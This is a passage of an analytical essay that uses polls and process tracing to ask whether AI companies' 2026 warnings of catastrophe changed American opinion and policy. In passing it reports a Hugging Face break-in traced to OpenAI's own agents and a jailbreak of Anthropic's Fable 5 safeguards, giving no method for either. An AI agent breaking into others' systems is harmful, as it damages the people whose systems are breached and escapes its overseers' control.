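| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 points | −5.1 to +2.3 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 points | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 points | +9.0 to +16.1 |

For the question about AI's impact, surveying the same people in each round reduced the margin of error on the change from 4.8 points to 3.7. Fresh samples would have needed about two-thirds more people in each round to match that. A panel can also detect opposite shifts that cancel out in the average. If a tenth of the public became more alarmed and another tenth became less alarmed, two separate samples would show no change, but a panel would show that a fifth of people had changed their minds.

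Several major warnings came between the two rounds. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public in April, published *When AI builds itself* in June, and then called for mandatory testing. Yet the share of people who expected AI to harm the country did not rise. People did not report hearing more about AI either, with 78 percent having heard at least a moderate amount in the first round and 76 percent in the second. There is no sign that the warnings changed the wider public's overall view of AI.

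Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so it could have missed a narrower effect on credibility. People who have answered the same questions before may also pay more attention to the subject or try to keep their answers consistent. The second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. A third round with the same people would therefore have a baseline from before that news, but if it took place after September, its results would combine the effects of the break-in and the warnings.

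### The break-in, data centers and jobs

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest of the other influences to separate from the warnings, because Amodei used it as an argument in his September essay. The timing of the Reuters/Ipsos polls helps a little, because news of the attack was already out when Ipsos asked its August question, so the initial reaction can't explain a rise between August and September. Later revelations could, and so could people first hearing of the attack after the August poll. Most of Engagious's August participants had never heard of it.

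Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Runaway AI therefore does not appear to have become the public's main fear after the attack and the companies' warnings. The companies warn about both dangers, so this doesn't show that people ignored them. It does suggest that answers to a general question about harm from AI will often reflect fear of what other people will do with it.

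Data centers became much less popular over the same months. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. This opposition could spill over into opinions of AI in general, as with the environmental texts that Brodeur and colleagues tested.

In the panel, however, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points while the expectation that AI would harm the country stayed flat. People can evidently turn against data centers without changing their view of AI, at least for a few months. The data center backlash is therefore a weaker explanation for rising fear of AI than it appears, though it may still explain some of the demand for slower development.

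Concern about jobs probably matters more. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce employment over twenty years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. In Gallup's, which asked about ten years, the share rose from 73 to 79 percent in a single year. In the October poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, almost twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. CBS found that people who feared for jobs also tended to be more pessimistic about AI in general.

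The same person can also hold more than one of these fears. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the 1984 film *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. Executives' warnings about unemployment may have encouraged his worry about his job, but his other worry came from the film.

### Believing in the danger and acting on it

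In The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity to extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reported that 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

It also follows that about two-thirds of the voters who did prioritize AI did not think extinction was likely. They may have been thinking about jobs, children or data centers. Politicians who hear from voters about AI are therefore hearing mostly from people who are not convinced by the companies' most serious warnings.

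The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes further than the numbers support. People can care about extinction and still put the rent first, especially if they see no way to prevent extinction. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said of AI. Others may expect the danger to arrive long after the next election. Some will have agreed that extinction was likely without believing it the way they believe prices are rising.

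Jain argued that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compared this to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. On this view, warnings might create a belief that has little effect until something goes wrong. The Hugging Face attack, about six weeks after the survey, was a modest test of this, and repeating the question on priorities would show whether the attack changed them.

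The autumn polls can't substitute for that. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but most also said so about protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents could rate every goal as important, whereas people asked to choose two issues have to leave the others out.

### Trust in the people who warn

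Politico's poll contains the most direct evidence on whether people discount AI developers' warnings. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they are saying. Twenty-six percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. A substantial minority therefore shares the view behind the accusation that critics such as David Sacks have made against Anthropic.

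People can believe that someone is sincere without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none, and only 3 percent trusted them a lot. In Politico's poll, 50 percent thought the leaders' warnings were honest. If Politico's respondents had answered Quinnipiac's question the same way, at least 24 percent of them would have distrusted the leaders but thought their warnings were honest, since the two shares add up to 124 percent. The polls had different samples, so this figure is rough, but the overlap must be large.

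These people's views are consistent. A resident may believe a factory owner who says that his plant could explode and, for that reason, not trust him to run it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In a May poll reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities said the companies encourage people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers, while smaller majorities named scientific and medical progress.

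Attributing low trust to the warnings requires measurements from before they were made. Gallup has the longest comparable record, although its question is about businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Twenty-seven percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year. Concern about AI has also grown most in this age group, according to Pew's surveys.

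Politico's question about sincerity also has no earlier result for comparison. Public First asked it six weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares, when fewer people had a reason to connect Amodei's warnings with a stock price. If the proportion who call such warnings marketing has since risen well above 26 percent, the filing is an obvious possible cause.

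## What lawmakers and officials did after the warnings

Lawmakers and officials rarely answer surveys, and they often have reasons to say things in public that they don't believe. Researchers therefore study them one case at a time through process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking documents, timing and testimony for the steps the claim implies.

Timing can rule out a warning as the cause of a lawmaker's action, but it rarely shows that the warning was the cause, because several things usually happen in the same week. For example, the claim that Altman persuaded a senator to support licensing AI models would fail if she had introduced a licensing bill a month before he testified. The claim would be close to proven if her staff had written a memo the day after his testimony that recommended such a bill and gave the testimony as the reason, but most evidence is weaker than either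 of these.

A politician who repeats a lab's warning may have come to believe that AI is more dangerous than she had thought. She may instead have changed her policy position without changing her beliefs, perhaps because voters were angry or a colleague offered a deal. Or she may have changed neither, and be quoting the warning because it supports a position she already held. Only a change of belief is a credibility effect, though a well-chosen quotation can help persuade her colleagues.

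### The Senate hearings of 2023

Altman's testimony in May 2023 impressed some senators because he seemed to be arguing against his company's interest. Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Altman, proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced models, much as Altman had asked.

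But licensing had other supporters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, testified beside Altman and also called for a new agency. Blumenthal said he wanted to act because Congress had waited too long to regulate social media. A senator could want AI rules for that reason without thinking that AI might kill anyone.

The Senate was also interested in AI before Altman appeared. In April, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had announced his own effort to write AI rules. In March, Merve Hickok, who works on AI policy, had told a House committee that the country lacked the laws and expertise to manage the technology, as she recalls in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Altman probably did more to shape Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal than to put AI on the Senate's agenda.

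*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Congress introduced 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191 and passed 14. The new state laws covered issues such as police use of AI, privacy and deepfakes in political advertising, and some set up groups to study AI. If warnings of catastrophe had driven the increase, more of these laws would probably address catastrophe.

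President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed the companies' warnings more directly, because it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had visited the White House on 4 May, before Altman testified, so private conversations may have mattered more than his testimony. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said gave the president plenty more to worry about. The film may have been another influence on the order, though Reed's account doesn't prove it.

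Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress did not replace it. Senators had heard directly from technology executives at nine forums Schumer held without the press or public present, but they passed no comprehensive law. The report that followed the forums emphasized funding for AI and included little about guardrails. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away, while Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the closed meetings since June 2023, thought the secrecy had kept the public from understanding why action was needed.

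When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, asked him how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance. Altman said it would be disastrous and asked for light federal rules. Two years earlier, he had asked for licensing, which is a form of advance approval. AI models had become far more capable since then, so he probably had not simply stopped seeing a danger. But Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, and Cruz had called the hearing to discuss winning a race against China.

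Politicians can therefore influence what companies say. If executives ask for regulation only when senators favour it, the companies' warnings and political opinion will be correlated even if the warnings persuade nobody. This explanation fits Amodei less well, because in 2026 he asked for stricter rules from an administration that disliked them.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and again in May and June 2023, with about 500 people each time.

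| Local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| think so, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| think so, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| expect AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

For the whole sample, chance could explain a difference of about 6 points in support for regulation, so the 18-point rise is almost certainly real. Its cause is less clear, because ChatGPT came out between the two waves and the second wave coincided with Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other influences, though they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the worldwide surge in regulation. If enough officials answered before Altman testified on 16 May 2023, comparing their answers with later ones would give a rough estimate of his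 effect.

The officials' other answers suggest they were mostly thinking about more familiar problems. Across both waves, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected it to increase misinformation. About half felt they did not know enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Their views are therefore an imperfect guide to those of members of Congress.

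Support for regulation among Republican officials rose by 25 points in a year, which shows that officials' opinions can move quickly across party lines. At that time, nobody had yet made AI safety a test of loyalty to a president.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but on 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of the newer Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the ban as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

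LeCun blamed Anthropic's own talk of danger for the restriction, but he did not support the restriction itself. He compared it to banning the printing press, according to *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026). David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He said the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, then kept its consumer model on sale after learning of a serious weakness in the safeguards.

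According to Sacks, whose account appears in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the model's safeguards. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. Sacks did not say that Anthropic's rhetoric alone had caused the order. Anthropic replied that the weakness in the safeguards was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

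The order of events suggests that the reported weakness triggered the restriction. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable days earlier, people close to the matter said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June to report what its researchers had found, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Two months of warnings about Mythos had not led to any restriction, but one was in force by the evening of 12 June.

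The warnings may still have affected how officials read that report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. OpenAI's leading models had shown comparable abilities, according to The Irish Times, yet the government took no action against them. If the weakness alone had worried officials, they had reason to ask whether OpenAI's models shared it. Perhaps they singled out Mythos because Anthropic had spent two months describing it as exceptional. EFF, a digital rights group that has supported Anthropic in court, also thought the company had contributed to public anxiety about its models.

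But tests, rather than Anthropic's descriptions, could have shown officials that Mythos was exceptional. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fable 5 Crisis Continues* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, guessed that some people in the White House had not known that Fable had any hacking-related abilities. If he was right, those officials had not taken in the April warnings, so the warnings can hardly have primed them.

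Hostility to Anthropic could also explain why the government restricted only one company. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of his department. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Hegseth's remark doesn't show that he helped bring about the order. The Pentagon and other agencies were also still using Anthropic's models at the time.

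*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already exploited the weakness. The report's unnamed sources gave no evidence for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their discussions.

Officials treated the companies' statements roughly as the theory of discounting predicts. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it appeared to be speaking against its own interest when it reported a fault in Anthropic's product, whereas Amodei was defending a product he wanted to sell. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's account of the calls, in which officials were "unmoved by Amodei's arguments" because they regarded Amazon's findings as proof. People may therefore believe a company's warnings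 and then discount its reassurances.

Amodei's reassurances had some independent support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restriction. Amazon may also have wanted a less drastic response, since people familiar with the discussions said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised broader concerns about frontier models.

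If Anthropic had released Mythos as an ordinary upgrade, without warning of danger, Amazon's researchers could still have found the weakness. But officials would probably have been less likely to treat it as a national emergency, and Sacks could not have quoted the company's talk of cyberweapons. The weakness therefore best explains the timing, while the warnings and the feud are plausible reasons for the severity. An internal memo citing Anthropic's April announcement would considerably strengthen the case that the warnings contributed to it.

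The episode also probably does not reflect a new belief in catastrophic risk. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* joked that an administration that had mocked Biden's regulations had "caught the AI safety bug". But thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who was baffled that it wanted to export advanced AI chips to China while keeping British users away from American models. Officials who had come to fear advanced AI in general would presumably have worried about the chip exports too. The administration may have believed only that this particular model was unsafe at the time.

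Days before the order, Amodei himself had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department used a similar power without those protections. One person told Axios that the result was a de facto licensing regime. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*, by 25 June OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all agreed to submit models for voluntary government review, and officials were still pressing Meta to join them. Within a month the United States had moved towards the policy Amodei wanted, but through a dispute that left his company without its best product for at least part of that time.

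### Congress in September 2026

Politicians responded quickly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* had collected reactions from five of them by the afternoon of 9 September, the day after his post. The last column of the table shows what each had said or proposed earlier.

| Politician | Reaction in September | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz, Republican | Called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed | Opposed advance approval of AI and campaigned to beat China |
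| Senator Chris Murphy, Democrat | Accused companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first" | Called for urgent regulation in 2025 |
| Representative Ted Lieu, Democrat | Renewed his push for an AI kill switch | Already supported one |
| Representative Don Beyer, Democrat | Hoped that such warnings would show colleagues the need for broad regulation | Co-sponsored a bill on AI transparency in 2023 |
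| Senator Bernie Sanders, independent | Planned a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers" | Had proposed a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence |

None of them could have been responding to Amodei's call for a slowdown, because he published it three days later. Coxon's post was not a lab warning. Evan Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is harder to classify, because he led a team at Anthropic but gave a personal estimate, which some politicians may have taken for the company's view. People in Washington were also still uneasy about the Hugging Face attack.

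Four of the five already wanted to regulate AI. Coxon gave them an occasion to say so again, and Beyer openly hoped to use the warnings to persuade colleagues. Their statements may be sincere, but they are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind that week.

Murphy did respond directly to Anthropic earlier, in November 2025, when the company reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign. He wrote on X that AI would destroy us unless regulation became a national priority immediately. LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. Anthropic's report clearly prompted the senator's statement, but it described an attack that had already happened, which may be easier to believe than a forecast. Murphy had criticized technology companies for years, so even this report may have strengthened an existing belief more than it created a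 new one.

Cruz is the most likely to have changed his position, but he had also long wanted federal law to override state AI rules. In 2025 he led an attempt to stop states from enforcing theirs, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. By mid-September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a compromise draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Cruz could support the guardrails in order to get the override he already wanted.

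The draft became public two days after Amodei's essay. The negotiators are unlikely to have written it over a weekend, so the essay probably did not inspire it. The essay did not rescue the negotiations either. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control.

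By the end of the month, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, confirmed that their talks had stalled and said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that he was frustrated and still wanted to move forward. His willingness to negotiate is better evidence of a new position than his remark about frightening risks, because a remark is easy to make, but it doesn't establish whether he had come to believe in the danger.

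Trump called the warnings a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he nevertheless signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. He may have signed to calm voters or to head off a binding law. A president can evidently change AI safety policy without saying that he believes in the danger, so the accord is not evidence of a credibility effect on him.

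If Amodei had published nothing that September, the five politicians would have reacted the same way, and the Senate talks would probably have stalled at about the same time. It is less certain that the accord would still have happened. Amodei and Altman had publicly promised to give outside evaluators access to their companies, which made it easier for Trump to ask the industry to accept outside auditors. But those promises were commitments as well as warnings, and the political pressure from Coxon and Hugging Face would have existed anyway.

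### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. It also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll combined AI with data centers, so we can't tell from it how many of these voters feared a catastrophe.

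In its first major vote after the election, on 19 November, the Senate passed a bill 62 to 33 to speed up permits for energy projects and make data centers pay for the energy they use. The vote suggests that senators found the energy part of the issue more urgent. The Associated Press reported in *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026) that anger over data centers and electricity prices had helped Democrats win. Trump supported the bill because he expected it to produce more energy, but the House still had to approve it.

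Beyer and two colleagues launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which more than two dozen members had joined by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the caucus would investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release.

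The emphasis on incidents is consistent with the Hugging Face incident having mattered more than the essays. Amodei had requested audits like Cantwell's, but so had many academics and campaigners. The closest match to a lab's own warning is in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced models. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting it to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

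Anthropic had warned about exactly this in June, and the July open letter repeated the concern. Amodei's essay of 30 November came too late to have inspired Trahan, but the earlier texts could have. Process tracing could help show whether they did, because congressional offices keep drafts. A researcher could check when the provision first appeared and whether Trahan's staff had been reading *When AI builds itself*, talking to Anthropic's lobbyists or following researchers who had worried about self-improving machines for decades.

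The proposals may not become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts gridlock on many of them, with better odds for child safety measures and limits on chip exports.

If Congress passed limits on chips this winter, it would be especially easy to credit Amodei by mistake, because he has asked for them for years. But in November lawmakers were reacting to a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. They also learned that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. House leaders of both parties supported new restrictions in November. Some of them may believe that AI is dangerous, but wanting to keep a military advantage over China would be reason enough to support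 them.

### Regulating, restricting and racing

Officials can use a claim that AI is very dangerous to support different policies. Beyer took the September warnings as a reason for general regulation. Sacks used Anthropic's earlier descriptions of Mythos to justify restricting Anthropic. Others concluded that their own countries should build such systems.

Some European politicians responded to the June restriction in this last way. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call" for nations that depend on others for technology. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. Nolan reports that Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticized Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

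These politicians were responding to the loss of access, so Anthropic's warnings could have influenced them only indirectly, by making the restriction more likely. They were also building on existing plans. The European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI and cloud computing earlier that month, and Canada had promised to strengthen its AI sovereignty days before the order. Even so, Anthropic's warnings, which were intended to make the world more careful, may have helped persuade some politicians that their countries needed to catch up.

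American politicians can worry about AI's risks and still want the US to stay ahead of China. Cruz called the risks frightening but remained one of the loudest advocates of beating China. These positions are consistent if he thinks China would build the same systems with less care. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting democracies to stay ahead.

Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the June restriction could discourage AI labs from being open with the government about their models. It did not deter Amodei, who published his most alarming essay three months later. But other companies saw the government take a rival's best models off the market after that rival had called one of them too dangerous to release. If any of them decided to describe its next model more cautiously, outsiders would probably not find out.

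## Evidence that the warnings make building the systems seem acceptable

A normalization effect changes what people think of the builders, so polls about danger can't detect it. If lab warnings do make building such systems seem acceptable, people who hear them should become more likely to:

- think that somebody will inevitably build the systems;
- prefer careful building to stopping;
- trust the company that warns them as a responsible builder;
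- invest in that company or go to work for it.

All of these could also happen for reasons unrelated to the warnings, and pollsters collected most of the relevant data for other purposes.

### Expecting the systems to be built

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He wrote that its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or even since people learned to control fire. He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would build it nearly as fast.

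Most Americans expected advanced AI before he published the essay. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Seventy-five percent thought companies would develop "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems that match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and 67 percent expected superhuman AI.

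Just under two-thirds of the sample supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so roughly four in ten or more must have supported a pause even though they expected expert-level AI. Half thought companies would build it with minimal safeguards. Someone who accepted the case for a responsible developer building it would presumably expect more care.

Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do, such as deceiving humans. Eighty-six percent of high scorers expected expert-level AI, compared with 59 percent of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to call possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, by 79 percent to 48 percent. If expecting AI made people accept it, high scorers should have objected less. They were also older and better educated, though, so knowledge may not have caused either difference.

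The survey probably overstates how many people had thought about this for themselves. Before answering, participants read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, which makes its arrival sound likely. Repeating the survey could show whether the expectation grew after Amodei's 2026 essays. But the result would also reflect improvements in the models, which are a more obvious reason than an essay to expect further progress.

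### Slowing, pausing and stopping

YouGov's September 2026 survey for CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. Amodei had taken the same position days earlier. The result may reflect warnings like his making AI development seem acceptable, but people could also have reached this position without having heard of him. CBS News gave competition with China and hopes for medicine as reasons not to stop.

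In Politico's poll that same week, 48 percent of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported. Another 22 percent did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Politico did not offer slower development as an answer, so anyone who wanted the companies to slow down had to choose between a pause and carrying on. This may be why its results seem to contradict those of CBS News.

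Americans also preferred caution well before 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which far more of the 1,001 voters surveyed wanted to slow AI down than speed it up. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the result showed that ordinary people were much more cautious than elites. Fox News found a similar preference in December 2025, a month before *The Adolescence of Technology* was published.

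| Poll | Choice | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development, or continue | 48% | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing down would be good, or bad | 55% | 13% |
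| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible development matters more, or staying ahead of the world | 73% | 23% |

None of these questions offered a choice between building AI carefully and never building it. A person who wants to prohibit superhuman AI and a person who shares Amodei's views could give identical answers to all five. The different wordings also make it impossible to tell whether caution rose or fell between 2023 and 2026.

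Competition with China may explain some of the reluctance to stop, particularly among Republicans. In Politico's poll, Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 44 to 40 percent, while Kamala Harris's voters favoured one by 58 to 28. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not let other countries overtake it in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks (Dima 2026, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, a Romanian report on the poll).

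Politico also polled five other countries, and the results make competition look less important as a reason for opposing a pause. Support for a pause was 51 percent in Britain and 45 percent in Germany, with the American figure in between. If fear of losing the race were the main reason people didn't support a pause, Americans should have been clearly less willing to pause than people in countries without a leading AI company. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China, while far more thought it highly important to keep AI under human control.

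A general preference for compromise could produce the same results. People who know little about a subject often choose the middle option, and "slow down" sounds like a sensible compromise between "stop" and "carry on". Asking the same people about other technologies, such as gene editing and self-driving cars, would show how much of their answer is specific to AI.

Bryson Gillette asked a more relevant question in its survey. Thirty percent of adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Others said that developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can control it. The two answers together drew 64 percent, so about 34 percent chose the second. If lab warnings make building superhuman AI seem more acceptable, people who hear them should move from "never" to "only once it is safe". If the warnings only make the danger more believable, people should move the other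 way or stay where they are. No later poll appears to have repeated the question.

### Anthropic's reputation

Anthropic's warnings do not appear to have earned it a better reputation for responsibility than its rivals. In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent chose none of them or were unsure, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Google came first with 10 percent, so Anthropic got at most 10 percent. Veleonis advises companies on public opinion and has an interest in showing that they have a problem with trust.

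Amodei was less unpopular than some other executives in the same survey. His net rating, the share of people who viewed him positively minus the share who viewed him negatively, was −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Mark Zuckerberg. But Microsoft's Satya Nadella was at −3. Respondents also viewed Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google much more favourably than Anthropic, probably because people have used their products for years.

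Young adults answered differently in a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that summer. More than three in four people aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70 percent distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). More than two-thirds also distrusted the heads of Alphabet, Nvidia, Palantir and SpaceX (Common Dreams, *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers*, 2026).

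Fewer people know Amodei than Altman, which might explain both results. People with no opinion of Amodei pull his net rating towards zero, which would make him look better than Altman among voters. But people who have never heard of him may well say they don't trust him, which would make him look worse among the young. A pollster would have to compare the two men among people who recognize both names to separate what people think of them from how well known they are.

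When people did praise Anthropic, it was often for something other than its warnings. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told participants that the company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and asked what they thought about AI in war. People from both parties praised the refusal, and one wrote that "Anthropic should get a medal." The government had punished the company for refusing, and the refusal could explain Amodei's lead over Altman that May even if his essays had no effect.

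By July, Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, thought most of that goodwill had gone. In *Dario takes it on the chin*, he cited a Wall Street Journal report on complaints about Anthropic, including objections to its business practices and a feeling that its doomerism was overdone. He thought the turning point had been Amodei's refusal to join much of the industry in supporting open models, a refusal many people saw as self-serving. If he is right about the goodwill, Anthropic gained it by refusing the Pentagon and lost it partly because of the warnings. However, Marcus has criticized both Altman and Amodei for years, and he was describing the mood among people who follow the industry closely.

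Warnings of catastrophe may also be a poor way to win the public's trust because other dangers worry people more. Anthropic commissioned YouGov to survey nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Sixty-four percent feared that AI would take people's jobs, but only 27 percent feared a rogue AI, the least common fear on the list, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. A reputation for preventing an AI takeover matters little to someone who mainly fears being laid off, though investors and recruits may value it more.

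### Money and recruits

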